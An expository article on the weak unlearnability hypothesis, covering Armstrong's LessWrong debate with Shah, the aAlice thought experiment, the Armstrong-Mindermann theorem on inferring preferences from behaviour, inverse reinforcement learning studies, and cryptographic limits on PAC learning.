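# The weak unlearnability hypothesis: whether some minds or data are beyond human comprehension

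## What the weak unlearnability hypothesis claims

The weak unlearnability hypothesis is the conjecture that a clever, well-equipped learner could study an alien mind for as long as anyone could reasonably ask and still fail to work out how that mind thinks and what it wants. It belongs to epistemology, the study of knowledge and its limits.

The hypothesis concerns what psychologists call a theory of mind, the assumptions one mind uses to infer another's beliefs, wants and mistakes from what it does and says. For example, someone who sees a stranger patting his pockets at a locked door infers that he wants to get in, believed he had a key, and has probably mislaid it. The onlooker relies on assumptions that most humans share, and is usually right. A being from another planet would have to learn those assumptions by study, and the hypothesis is that study might not be enough.

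Stuart Armstrong, a researcher on AI alignment (the attempt to make AI systems pursue what people want), proposed the hypothesis on the online forum LessWrong in a post titled *How an alien theory of mind might be unlearnable*. GreaterWrong, a mirror of the forum, lists the post under 3 January 2022.

### The dispute behind the post

Armstrong was answering a challenge in a debate on LessWrong. By early December 2021, contributors were arguing over how much an AI system would need to know about human values before people could safely give it power. *Are there alternative to solving value transfer and extrapolation*, a post from that time, discusses a proposal by Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher. Shah thought a system wouldn't need to work out human values in advance if it was well motivated and asked people what they preferred. It would explain the options and their consequences clearly.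 If people's answers would depend on the wording of a question, it would first ask them how they wanted the question to be put.

The post's objection is that an answer is only useful to someone who can interpret it. The machine needs some understanding of the person even to know when to ask. For example, "Shall I move six cm to the right?" is usually a pointless question, but it is vital if there is a cat between the machine and the wall.

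In the comments, Shah moved the argument from machines to people. He argued that a human, Alice, could help another human, Bob, without a full account of what Bob would want on reflection, and that she could also help an alien. She would make mistakes, but presumably not catastrophic ones. Armstrong disagreed. If the alien were different enough from humans, he argued, Alice would need its theory of mind to understand what it wanted and to help it without manipulating it. Otherwise she would be "just projecting human assumptions" onto its behaviour and statements. Shah agreed that she should learn the alien's theory of mind first, and be very conservative until she had. But he found it "pretty surprising" that she might be unable to learn it, however intelligent she was.

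Their views were closer than this suggests, since both thought that Alice needed the theory of mind. They disagreed about whether she could get it and how safe she would be in the meantime. Shah himself pointed out a case that caution doesn't cover. An alien might consider any universe in which a particular word is spoken the worst possible one, and a careful visitor could say that word by accident. He set the case aside because such values seem structurally very different from human ones, but whether alien values differ in structure from ours is the question at issue.

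### The strong and weak versions

Armstrong distinguished two claims. The strong unlearnability hypothesis is that Alice could not learn an alien theory of mind even with infinite time and total rationality. The weak version is that a smart and motivated Alice, with a lot of resources and data, could not learn one in reasonable time. The strong claim implies the weak one, but the weak claim could be true even if the strong one is false, because an alien theory of mind might be learnable in principle but take too long to learn.

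Armstrong later added a note to the post that changes how the weak version should be read. Based on an earlier proof about goals and behaviour, he holds that observation alone can never determine what a mind wants, however much time the learner has, so she must also make some assumptions. The open practical question is whether a few trivial assumptions would be enough, or whether she would need many detailed and subtle ones that she has no way of guessing.

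Neither version can be tested as it stands. Anyone who wanted to test the weak one would have to settle several things first.

- Who is learning? "Smart and motivated" describes a good doctoral student and also an intellect far beyond any human one. Where the learner starts from matters too. Experimental psychologists make progress with human subjects, but as one participant in the discussion observed, they begin with roughly the theory of mind that their subjects have.
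- What tools does she have? She might only be able to watch, or she might be able to trade with the aliens and see what they give up for what. Access to their brains would help more, provided that someone could tell her which region deals with pleasure and which with memory.
- How long is reasonable? Armstrong gives no figure. If a mind took three centuries to understand, the hypothesis would be true for any single researcher and false for a patient civilisation.
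- How much must she learn? Armstrong says that it hardly matters if a few less important parts stay out of reach, and that the real question is how hard it is to learn enough. One commenter thought that he still treated the matter as too much of a yes-or-no affair, and suggested a yardstick. Take Armstrong's own theory of mind and see how well it does on his best friend, on a random person from another culture and generation, and on a whole population making a collective decision. Then ask how near to that anyone could come with aliens.
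- Can the aliens answer back? In non-interactive learning Alice only observes them. In interactive learning she can question them, and they can try to correct her.

Armstrong's main argument is a story in which the last of these goes wrong. Intuitively, it seems very reliable, because a person whom the learner has misunderstood can surely tell her so.

### The story of aAlice

We have no aliens to study, so Armstrong reversed the problem. He imagined an alien Alice, called aAlice, trying to learn the theory of mind of humans. Human readers know roughly what she should find, so they can see where she goes wrong.

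She soon notices that what humans say depends on whether they are in public or in private, and on whether they are worked up or calm. She wants to know which statements are sincere. In her own species, sincere statements are nearly always the ones made in public and with strong feeling, and she concludes that the same is true of humans. She therefore takes private and calm remarks to be a kind of social noise.

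She finds plenty of evidence for her view. Some humans write calmly about the authenticity of strong emotion, and she takes this as truth slipping out even in their irrational mode. Humans often praise powerful people in public and mock them in private, but they also go out of their way to be servile to those people, which fits the praise better than the mockery. An economist would say that their behaviour reveals their preference. She supposes the mockery is for social bonding. She knows that public, emotional speech is full of contradictions, and she has several theories to explain them. Private, calm speech is full of contradictions too, and under her theories those are harder to explain.

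If aAlice can only observe, she is more or less stuck. Humans do most of their careful thinking about what they really want when they are calm and in private, and she has learned to discount what they say then. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in light of evidence, shows why this is a problem. When she hears a calm statement that contradicts her theory, she should multiply the odds that she is wrong by a ratio: the probability of such a statement if she is wrong, divided by its probability if she is right. But she thinks humans make these statements out of convention, whatever they actually want, so she expects to hear them either way. The ratio is therefore close to one, and her odds barely change however many such statements she collects.

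Suppose humans can talk to her. Their first instinct is to take her aside and calmly explain the mistake. She calmly agrees, because she thinks that a calm private statement commits nobody to anything and that agreeing is good manners. The humans may go away believing they have corrected her. Out of consideration for them, she saves her real conclusions for public, emotional occasions, when humans are least inclined to take a speaker at her word. It could be a long time before anyone noticed a problem. Even then, the humans would have to interpret her, and she may act the same way whether she is benevolent and believes their public outbursts or whimsical and believes their private remarks.

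Armstrong then supposes that the humans get past this and understand her completely. They try to correct her by speaking publicly and emotionally, which is the kind of speech she trusts. But other humans are also shouting in public, many of them saying the opposite, and she has no reason to believe this group over the others. She even has some reason to discount this group, because they planned their outburst calmly and in private, and it sounds planned. She has always known that her division of human speech was only approximate, so she refines it by adding that private, calm sentiments are just as insincere when humans express them publicly and emotionally.

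In a footnote, Armstrong points out that this refinement is true. The staged outbursts are about as sincere as the calm remarks behind them. Her error is in the value she gives to the calm remarks. Because the humans told her something true without fixing that error, they made her harder to correct and removed one more way they might have changed her mind.

Humans also have a poor grasp of how they read one another, much as they can catch a ball without being able to say how, and they would notice many features of their own minds only on meeting minds of a different kind. Much of what they first told aAlice would be wrong or only partly specified, so she could reasonably ignore it. Armstrong thinks the same difficulty explains why anthropologists use participant observation, in which the researcher joins in the life of a community instead of only questioning its members. Until she knows the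 culture, she cannot tell when people are likely to be honest, or even what their words mean to them. However, the anthropologist is human, so she can use a human theory of mind while she takes part.

### How much the story proves

Several readers thought Armstrong had made his case too easy to argue. One was surprised by aAlice's confidence, and had expected a story about an unlearnable mind to show a learner paralysed by doubt. Armstrong questioned whether she was overconfident at all, since her predictions of human behaviour might by now be far better than humans' own. Whether her confidence was justified would depend on whether she had "the right kind of philosophical uncertainty", which she would not gain from predicting well.

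Another reader, a human, denied that private, calm speech is closer to people's real values. People sometimes say things in distress that they do not mean, but they also use excitement to say what they would otherwise hold back. The objection weakens Armstrong's story, because aAlice may be less wrong than he needs her to be. It also suggests that humans have not settled the point among themselves, even though they share biology and culture.

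The more serious limitation is that Armstrong chose an error that discredits the channel through which correction would come. Many errors do not do this. An alien who believed that humans sleep for pleasure would soon learn otherwise if she kept some of them awake. Even aAlice might be able to correct her error by comparing what people say in each setting with facts that they have a motive to hide. The story shows that an intelligent learner can hold a false theory of mind that fits her observations and lets her explain away honest attempts to correct it. A thought experiment cannot show how often real learners would adopt such a theory.

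Armstrong left open whether the problem is unsolvable, writing, "I'm not sure." A learner may need only a few key normative assumptions, meaning assumptions about a mind's goals or rationality that observation cannot supply, and be able to learn the rest through patient fieldwork. He uses the story of aAlice to warn that these assumptions may have to be much stronger than anyone expects. For human minds, he later suggested that language models could supply some of them, in a post that GreaterWrong lists as *Large language models can provide "normative assumptions" for learning human preferences* (2 January 2023). Such models would be of little use to a student of aliens, because they learn mostly from what humans have written.

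### From minds to data

One commenter offered two pieces of evidence from Earth for the weak hypothesis. The first was that humpback whales sing songs that can go on for days, and after decades of study people do not really understand what the whales are saying. The second was that the output of machine learning can be very counterintuitive to humans. The commenter cited Deep Dream, a Google program that exaggerates the patterns a neural network detects in a picture until eyes and animals appear all over it. Aliens might be much harder to understand than either, because they would have evolved separately for billions of years, while whales are distantly related to humans and machine learning was built by them.

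Someone replying in the thread accepted this for complex aliens but doubted it for simple ones. The original commenter conceded that people might well understand an alien equivalent of a flatworm, but wondered whether that was what anyone wanted to know. The concession still narrows the hypothesis, because it means that being alien is not enough to make a mind unlearnable and that its complexity must also contribute.

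Another suggestion in the reply was that a trained machine learning system can be thought of as a program produced by its training data, in which case the data may be what baffles people. The commenter then asked whether humans are even capable of understanding a huge body of data in something like the way the algorithm does, and added, "My intuition says no, but it's an open question."

This widened the hypothesis from minds to any source, which can mean whatever produces the data to be understood, whether a mind, a language, a signal or a dataset. Whale song is the weaker evidence of the two examples, because decades without a translation support unlearnability only if the songs contain something to translate. In machine learning, the data at least clearly contain something to find, because a trained system uses it.

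### Predicting, explaining and interpreting

Extending the hypothesis to data makes it easier to see that "understanding" was ambiguous from the start. Understanding a source can mean predicting what it will do, explaining how it does it, or interpreting what it means or wants.

A learner can have the first of these without the last. Suppose a woman sees the man across the street leave his house at ten past six every morning with a bag on his shoulder and come back an hour later with wet hair. After a month she can predict when he will leave and return. She can also explain the wet hair, because there is a swimming pool round the corner. But she doesn't know whether he loves swimming, is reluctantly following his doctor's advice, or wants an hour away from his family. If the pool closed for a week, she couldn't say whether he would be disappointed or relieved. Watching him for another year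 would improve her predictions, but it might not teach her why he swims or how he feels about it.

aAlice is in the same position on a larger scale. She may predict humans superbly, and her failure is one of interpretation. The distinction also answers an objection from a commenter who could not see how any physical thing could be unlearnable. In principle, the commenter argued, one could simulate Armstrong, record his reaction to every possible state of the world, and so understand him perfectly. Armstrong replied that perfect prediction would not reveal his preferences, and that simulating every particle in his brain would not do so either. Preferences, in his view, are an interpretation of a system and not a fact about it. A reader who thinks that preferences are facts about the brain will reject this answer, and with it much of the case for the strong version.

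The hypothesis is therefore a different claim depending on which kind of understanding it denies, and different evidence bears on each.

| What the learner cannot do in reasonable time | What would count against the claim |
|---|---|
| Predict the source | Forecasts that keep succeeding on new data |
| Explain the source | An account of its workings good enough to foresee what happens when someone alters them |
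| Interpret the source | Correction by the source itself, if the learner can tell real agreement from courtesy |

Armstrong's argument concerns the bottom row. Success in the top row does not weaken it, nor would a failure to predict prove it, since people can know what a gambler wants without being able to forecast his next bet. There is nothing to interpret in data that no mind produced, such as a century of rainfall readings, so anyone who calls such data unlearnable must mean that people cannot predict or cannot explain it.

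## Why behaviour alone does not reveal what a mind wants

Armstrong's claim that observation can never determine what a mind wants rests on a proof he had published with Sören Mindermann, a machine learning researcher. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) imagine an observer who knows an agent's surroundings and what it would do in any situation that could arise there. She can already predict it perfectly, so she would learn nothing by watching it for longer. They ask whether she can also work out what it wants.

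Three terms describe the agent. Its policy, π, specifies what it does in every situation. Its reward function, R, gives each action in each situation a number between −1 and 1, according to how much the agent wants it. Its planner, p, turns those wants into actions, and includes all the agent's biases and mistakes. An account of the agent is a pair (p, R), and it fits the behaviour if p(R) = π, which means that an agent with that planner and reward function would do exactly what this one does.

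Their first theorem is that for any policy π and any reward function R, some planner p produces π when given R. The proof uses a planner that ignores the reward function and always produces π, so p(R) = π for every R. The agent's behaviour therefore rules out no reward function. It also rules out few planners, because any planner that produces π from some reward function fits the behaviour when paired with that reward function.

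Armstrong and Mindermann call the proof trivial and compare the result to David Hume's argument that facts about what is cannot establish what ought to be without a further assumption.

### Three accounts of one alien

Suppose an alien lives in a room with a lamp and a switch. It always presses the switch when the lamp is on and never touches it when the lamp is off. Here are three accounts of what it is doing.

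| Situation and action | Reward R | Reward −R | No preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lamp on, press switch (observed) | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Lamp on, leave it alone | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Lamp off, press switch | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Lamp off, leave it alone (observed) | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Planner that fits | Choose the highest reward | Choose the lowest reward | Follow a fixed routine |

With reward R, the alien likes the dark and is good at getting it. With −R, it likes the light but always does the worst thing for itself. In the last column, it wants nothing and presses the switch by reflex.

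The observer can't tell these apart by waiting or by moving the alien to other rooms, because an agent that maximises R and an agent that minimises −R would behave identically in every room. Most people would say that the alien likes the dark, and they might well be right, but they would be assuming that creatures are usually fairly good at getting what they want. This is a normative assumption, which nothing the alien does could establish.

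Researchers already knew of milder ambiguities. Doubling every reward, for example, does no harm because it leaves the agent's preferences in the same order. Other ambiguities disappear if the observer sees a perfectly rational agent act in enough different environments. The ambiguity in the lamp room is worse because it comes from not knowing how rational the agent is.

It could also be costly. Suppose the observer wants to help the alien and takes over the switch. Her regret is the reward the alien would have got from the best possible policy, minus what it gets from hers. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues, which shows that whatever policy π she follows, the worst case is bad:

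max over R of Regret(π, R) ≥ ½ × max over π′ and R of Regret(π′, R)

In words, under some reward function that she cannot rule out, her regret would be at least half the largest regret possible under any policy. The lamp example shows why the bound is half. Suppose the lamp is on and she must act once. If she presses the switch and the alien loves light, the alien gets −1 when it could have had 1, so her regret is 2, the maximum. If she leaves the switch alone and the alien loves the dark, her regret is also 2. Her safest option is to toss a coin, which gives an expected regret of 1, half the maximum, whichever the alien loves.

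*Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) contains a similar proof about systems that know a person only from an archive of past records. Suppose two possible worlds would produce the same archive, but the person prefers a different action in each. The system's chances of choosing correctly in the two worlds add up to at most one, so in at least one of them it is wrong half the time or more. A longer archive of the same kind doesn't help. Reliable statements from the person, experiments, or good reasons for excluding one of the worlds could help.

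### Why the simplest account may not be the true one

Infinitely many theories fit any body of data, and scientists usually choose among them by preferring simple ones, a practice known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this preference is not enough to infer from behaviour what a mind wants. They measure the simplicity of an account by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs it.

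No pair can be much simpler than the policy, because applying p to R gives the policy. But some absurd pairs, which Armstrong and Mindermann call degenerate, are hardly more complicated than the policy, so they are close to the minimum possible length. A program describing the agent that wants nothing needs only the policy and a line or two that discards the reward. Another absurd pair combines a planner that chooses the biggest immediate reward with a reward function that gives 1 for whatever the agent does anyway. This pair implies that a man who loses his keys wanted to lose them. A third reverses both signs, so that the planner chooses the smallest immediate reward and the reward function gives -1 for whatever the agent does.

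The true pair of planner and reward function also has an opposite, made by putting a minus sign in front of each. The two signs cancel out, so the opposite pair fits the behaviour equally well. It is only a few symbols longer, but every goal in it is reversed.

To show that simplicity would actively mislead the observer, Armstrong and Mindermann also need the true pair to be noticeably longer than the degenerate ones, which they offer as a conjecture. Their main argument is that a true account of a human must include many details about bias that the degenerate accounts leave out. For example, in one experiment the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account would have to get the size of every such effect right. It would also have to settle what counts as irrational,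 a question on which cultures differ and individuals change their minds.

The results about simplicity also depend on the programming language. Someone could invent a language in which the true pair is a single character and all the others are enormously long. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such cases by requiring a "reasonable" language, in which a few basic operations, such as reversing a sign or applying a planner to a reward function, need only short programs. They leave "short" to intuition and acknowledge that nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable in general. They also sketch a proof that counting a program's running time as well as its length would not help.

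A critic on LessWrong objected to the conjecture, arguing that human behaviour may be complicated because complicated goals and a complicated planner produce it. If so, the shortest program for the behaviour may work by computing the true goals and planner, and the degenerate accounts would be slightly longer because they would have to contain that program. The critic also thought the argument proved too much. A physicist could "explain" the history of the universe with laws that do nothing and initial conditions that list every event, but nobody takes this as a reason to give up on simple laws.

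Armstrong replied that dividing behaviour into goals and biases adds information that the behaviour does not contain, and that nobody has found a simple way to compute a person's biases from their behaviour. The failure to find one is fairly weak evidence, since people have often failed to find short programs that existed. The critic's objection weakens the conjecture more than the point about opposites, because even if the true pair were the shortest, its opposite would be almost as short.

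Armstrong also conceded that an observer could rule out the degenerate pairs with about two bits of information, the equivalent of two yes-or-no answers. But he expected other pairs, nearly as bad, to take their place, and he thought that excluding all of those would more or less require the observer to supply the right answer herself.

### Would a copy of the brain settle it?

Armstrong told the commenter who proposed simulating him that preferences are an interpretation, not a fact. This did not satisfy everyone. One reply was that people know their own preferences, so an exact simulation must contain that knowledge, and an outsider should be able to find it. A similar comment was that the owner of a brain can hardly know anything that the owner of a perfect copy could never learn.

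An example in Armstrong and Mindermann's paper gives these readers some support. Alice is playing poker with Bob. She has a very strong hand, but he is betting as if his is stronger. She calls instead of folding, which means she matches his bet and they compare hands. Perhaps she wants his money and has worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or perhaps she is attracted to Bob, hopes to flatter him by losing, and has concluded from his confidence that she will lose. The two goals are exact opposites in this hand, and she is rational in either case. Someone who could read the procedure in her head might see whether it used the cards or Bob's confidence, and so learn what she wanted.

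That works only if the reader knows which part of the procedure represents the cards and which represents Bob. A programmer may have labelled the parts of a program, but a brain has no labels. Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher, once asked Armstrong whether a perfect model of the brain would help. Byrnes guessed that it wouldn't unless someone also supplied a function for turning a snapshot of the brain into beliefs, preferences and biases. Armstrong later thought that a learner with access to the brain would probably need fewer labels, but would still need some. Even with a complete wiring diagram, the learner could swap the labels "belief" and "preference" without contradicting anything in it.

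The reader who had appealed to self-knowledge came to accept part of this. The reader agreed that finding someone's values in a simulation would first require specifying which part of it feels like having values, which is much the same problem. A method that found the right part in human brains would also do worse on other kinds of mind.

However, Armstrong's reply goes further than the theorem. The theorem starts from a policy, and a brain contains more than a policy, so the theorem doesn't show that a brain scan would leave open what the brain's owner wants. That depends on whether preferences are facts about brains, which philosophers dispute. Someone who thinks they are can say that the scan contains the answer and the observer just doesn't know how to read it. For an alien brain, the question would then be how long it takes to learn to read the scan, which is a question about the weak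 hypothesis.

### Learning the biases from examples

Rohin Shah, whose doubts prompted Armstrong's post, had already tried to get around the theorem. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) wanted a program to learn how people plan without being told which biases to expect. They give the example of a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. She may have wanted to finish sooner and underestimated the work, but her behaviour is also consistent with wanting to finish even later and overestimating it.

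They accepted that no amount of data would be enough without assumptions. They assumed that an agent plans the same way on similar tasks, which they call a strong assumption. They also assumed either that the agent is close to optimal, or that the learner already knows what the agent wants in some tasks.

The test subjects were simulated agents moving around a 14-by-14 grid in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. Some agents planned perfectly. Others were short-sighted, overconfident, overcautious or easily tempted by a nearby reward. Each type also had a noisier version. The learner received 8,000 demonstrations. The researchers then measured how much of the maximum reward an ideal planner would earn by pursuing the goals the learner had inferred.

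A learner given the agent's goals in 7,000 of the demonstrations scored 89.5% on average. One given none of the goals, but which started by assuming the agent was nearly optimal, scored 86.4%. The same kind of learner scored 67.0% when it assumed throughout that the agent was perfectly rational, and 79.7% when it assumed throughout that the agent was rational with random slips. Without any starting assumption about rationality, the score fell to 2.6%.

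The learner that scored 2.6% had learned almost nothing about what the agents wanted, but it was very good at predicting what they would do. When the researchers moved the walls, it correctly predicted 72.4% of an optimal agent's moves, against 63.6% for the version that had started from near-optimality.

It is encouraging that one crude assumption helped so much, but the assumption was true of most of these agents because the researchers had built them that way. Learning the planner also lowered the score for an optimal agent, from 98.1% for exact calculation with the right assumption to 86.9% for the learner that had known most of the goals. Shah and his colleagues concluded that the loss from using a neural network as the planner outweighed the benefit of learning the biases.

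### What other methods assume

Most researchers in this field, which computer scientists call inverse reinforcement learning, assume a planner instead of trying to learn it. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compare the field with a branch of economics that infers preferences from choices, and find that both assume people act to maximise an expected reward. This assumption can work well. The largest published application Rawat and Rust know of used 110 million Google Maps trips to infer how travellers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16–24%. Some researchers make a weaker assumption. *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025), on robots that learn tasks from a few demonstrations, uses a planner with limited rationality.

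An agent's bias can even help an observer infer what he wants, if she knows about the bias. *Human irrationality* (2021) describes a person near a hole, with a reward on either side. A rational person walks away from the hole whichever reward is larger, so his choice doesn't reveal which one he prefers. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward. But an observer who didn't know he was an optimist could easily draw the wrong conclusion from the same walk.

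Even with the correct planner, behaviour does not fully determine the reward function. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) sets out the standard result for an agent that usually picks the better action, with a known pattern of randomness. Suppose someone gives the agent a bonus for entering a room and takes it back, adjusted for the delay, when the agent leaves. The agent has no reason to change its route, so no amount of data on its behaviour can reveal whether the bonus exists. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to more general settings, where behaviour also does not determine the rewards for things the agent never does.

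This ambiguity matters when the environment changes. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) shows that a reward function learned in one environment can fail in another, and that a suitable set of environments narrows the possibilities. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) applies the same idea to games. It assumes an approximately optimal player and a simple linear reward, and aims to recover only the parts of the reward that affect strategy. All this work starts with an assumption about how the agent plans. No set of environments alone would distinguish the alien that likes the dark from the one that loves the light but always acts against that preference.

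Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, think any assumed planner will be at least slightly wrong for humans, since a complete account of how preferences produce behaviour would answer many of the main questions of psychology and cognitive science. For the most common models of behaviour, they work out how much ambiguity remains and how far a real agent can depart from the model before the inference fails. They also cite experiments by Chan and colleagues, who found that a wrong model can cause large errors in the inferred reward, but that the errors shrink as the model improves. A rough theory of how an alien plans might therefore be useful, but someone studying aliens could not measure the errors as Chan and colleagues did, because there would be no independent record of what the aliens wanted.

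Small changes in the assumptions can greatly affect how much an agent's choices reveal about its preferences. *Choice via AI* (2026) considers an agent that first interprets the options on offer and then picks its favourite from the options as it interprets them. Its choices leave its preferences "completely unidentifiable" under a weak condition on how it interprets the options, but reveal them fully under a stronger condition.

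In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026) tested whether they could influence people to express their preferences in the way a learner's model assumes, instead of changing the model to fit people. Something similar might be possible with cooperative aliens, but only after they and humans understood each other well enough for the aliens to follow instructions.

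### What the theorem supports

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem is about interpreting a mind. It assumes that the observer can already predict everything the agent will do, so it gives no reason to think that prediction is hard. Prediction can still be hard for real observers, because they see only a sample of behaviour. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) explains that a sample only partly reveals how an agent understands its surroundings, so in a new setting the observer may be able to name only a range of things the agent might do.

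The theorem supports the strong unlearnability hypothesis for a learner who brings no assumptions about goals or rationality. Infinite time and perfect logic don't supply those assumptions. Conversation doesn't either, because the policy already includes the alien's answer to every possible question. Alice must still assume something about when the alien is sincere, and this is where she went wrong. A learner who happened to start with the right assumptions could arrive at the right answer, but she couldn't confirm from behaviour alone that she had.

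The theorem gives much less support to the weak hypothesis. It applies to humans as well as aliens, yet humans often agree about what other humans want. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share normative assumptions that they did not learn from observation. Some of these assumptions might also hold for aliens. A species that wanted to survive but consistently defeated its own aims would probably not last long, so it seems reasonable to assume that aliens are moderately competent. That assumption would rule out the self-defeating alien in the lamp room, but we still couldn't tell from it whether aliens mean what they say in public.

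The theorem does not establish how many assumptions would be enough, for either humans or aliens. In Armstrong's pessimistic case, beliefs, preferences and biases are so tangled in the human brain that even many examples would not separate them.

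## What learning theory proves about sources that cannot be learned in reasonable time

Armstrong and Mindermann gave their observer complete knowledge of the agent's behaviour, so their theorem does not address how long it takes to acquire that knowledge. Computational learning theory, a branch of computer science, studies how many examples and how much calculation a learner needs to predict a source. Researchers in this field have described sources that are small and work by known rules, yet nobody seems able to predict them in a reasonable time. Most of their proofs depend on unproven assumptions.

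### Probably approximately correct learning

The field's standard definition of learning goes back to *A Theory of the Learnable* (Valiant, 1984). People learn to recognise a table without instructions and find it hard to explain how they do it. Valiant asked which skills of this kind a machine could acquire from examples in a reasonable number of steps. By "reasonable" he meant polynomial, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. If a problem of size n takes n² steps, doubling n quadruples the work. If it takes 2ⁿ steps, adding one to n doubles the work.

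In probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, the learner sees random examples, each with the right answer, and has to find a rule that gives the right answers to new examples drawn in the same way. The rule may be wrong on a small fraction, ε, of new examples. The learner may also fail to find a rule this accurate, with a small probability, δ, because the sample might be unrepresentative.

Suppose she knows that the true rule belongs to a finite class H. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014), in *Understanding Machine Learning*, prove that she has enough examples if their number, m, satisfies

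m ≥ (1/ε)(ln|H| + ln(1/δ))

Here |H| is the number of rules in the class and ln is the natural logarithm. With that many examples, she can choose any rule in H that agrees with all of them.

To prove the bound, we call a rule bad if it is wrong on more than a fraction ε of examples. A bad rule agrees with one random example with probability at most 1 − ε, and with all m examples with probability at most (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is no more than e^(−εm). There are at most |H| bad rules, so the probability that any bad rule agrees with all m examples is at most |H|e^(−εm). Requiring this to be at most δ and solving for m gives the bound.

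### A box with a 128-bit key

Imagine that explorers find a sealed alien box with 128 switches and a lamp. They can set the switches however they like and press a button, and the lamp either lights or stays dark. The same setting always gives the same result. The explorers also have the box's design, which shows a circuit that computes the result from the switch settings and a secret key, a string of 128 ones and zeros that the makers chose at random. The circuit computes a pseudorandom function, which means that without the key, no fast procedure can distinguish its results from coin tosses.

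There are 2¹²⁸ possible keys, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸. If the explorers set both ε and δ at 0.05, the bound comes to 20 × (88.72 + 3.00), or 1,835 observations at random settings. At one observation a minute, they would finish in about 31 hours. With a probability of at least 95%, any key that fitted all their observations would then correctly predict at least 95% of new results.

However, they still have to find a key that fits. Trying every key at 10¹⁸ a second would take about 10¹³ years, nearly 800 times the age of the universe. Making the key longer hardly changes how much data they need, but it greatly lengthens the search.

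| Length of key in bits | Observations that suffice | Time to try every key at 10¹⁸ a second |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 615 | A millionth of a second |
| 64 | 948 | 18 seconds |
| 80 | 1,169 | Two weeks |
| 128 | 1,835 | 10¹³ years |
| 256 | 3,609 | 4 × 10⁵¹ years |

Each extra bit in the key adds about 14 to the number of observations needed and doubles the number of keys to search. The explorers therefore have enough data by the second day, and more data would not solve their problem. With infinite time they could try every key, so the strong unlearnability hypothesis is false for the box, but the weak hypothesis is true unless there is a much faster way to find the key.

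The number of possible keys does not explain why the explorers fail. Suppose they find another box, with 81 switches, whose lamp lights only when certain switches are up and certain others are down. The remaining switches make no difference. Each switch can be required up, required down or ignored, so there are 3⁸¹ possible rules, slightly more than the number of keys for the original box. The bound is almost the same, at 1,840 observations. But Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David describe a fast method for learning rules of this kind. The explorers list every possible condition: switch 1 up, switch 1 down, switch 2 up, and so on. Each time the lamp lights, they cross out every condition that the setting broke. The remaining conditions form a rule that fits all the observations. A computer could find it in roughly 150,000 elementary steps, which would take much less than a second.

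They can solve this box one switch at a time, but they can't make gradual progress on the keyed box. In a well-designed cipher, a key with one wrong bit gives results that look unrelated to the true ones, so a nearly correct key looks no better than a random guess.

### Why computer scientists think the keyed box is hard

Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali (1983) showed how to build such a box in *How to Construct Random Functions*. They started from a one-way function, which is easy to compute but hard to reverse. Multiplication of large primes is a likely example, since a computer can multiply two of them quickly but may take an impractically long time to recover them from the product. Other researchers had already used one-way functions to make generators, which stretch a short random string into a longer one that no fast test can tell from a random string.

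Suppose a generator turns 128 bits into 256. The box puts its key through the generator and cuts the result in half. It keeps the left half if switch 1 is down and the right half if it is up. It then puts that half through the generator and uses switch 2 to choose between the halves of the new result. After 128 rounds it has reached one of 2¹²⁸ strings, and the lamp shows the first bit of that string. Nobody could write down a complete table of the lamp's behaviour, but the box can compute any entry in 128 short rounds.

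To prove that the results look random, Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali supposed that some fast test could tell them from coin tosses. They imagined a row of boxes running from the real one to a completely random one, each replacing one more round of the calculation with coin tosses than the one before. If the test's outcome differs noticeably between the two ends of the row, it must also differ noticeably between some pair of neighbours. Neighbouring boxes differ only in whether the strings at one round come from the generator or from coin tosses. One could therefore use the test to recognise the generator's output, which by assumption no fast test can do.

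The explorers would not do any better by choosing their settings cleverly. Goldreich and colleagues considered a learner who can only query the function, but can use each answer to choose the next query. She then picks an input she has not yet tried and sees either the true answer or a random string, with equal probability. No fast learner can tell which it is noticeably better than by guessing.

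Valiant concluded that if a cipher is secure even against an attacker who chooses which messages to encrypt, then no fast learner can work out how it encrypts them. Michael Kearns and Valiant (1989), in *Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata*, extended this to logical formulas and to machines that move between a fixed number of internal states, both of which look much less like ciphers. They proved that a fast general method for learning either would also break codes that cryptographers consider secure. They proved this by hiding a code inside the formula or the machine.

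All these results depend on unproven cryptographic assumptions. As Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David explain, nobody currently has a way to prove that a cryptographic system is unbreakable. Even a proof of P ≠ NP, the conjecture that some problems with easily checked solutions cannot be solved quickly, would not be enough. Cryptographers trust their assumptions mainly because people have long relied on them and nobody has refuted them. The theorems also describe what happens as keys get longer, and don't guarantee that any particular length is safe. The figure of 10¹³ years is how long the most obvious search would take, and someone might find a faster one.

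### Simple sources, helpful sources and partial success

The design of the keyed box would fit on a few pages, and its key would take no more computer memory than sixteen typed characters. The box is very simple, yet nobody could learn it by watching it, so complexity and unlearnability are different properties. People might well understand an alien flatworm, but its simplicity alone would not guarantee that they would.

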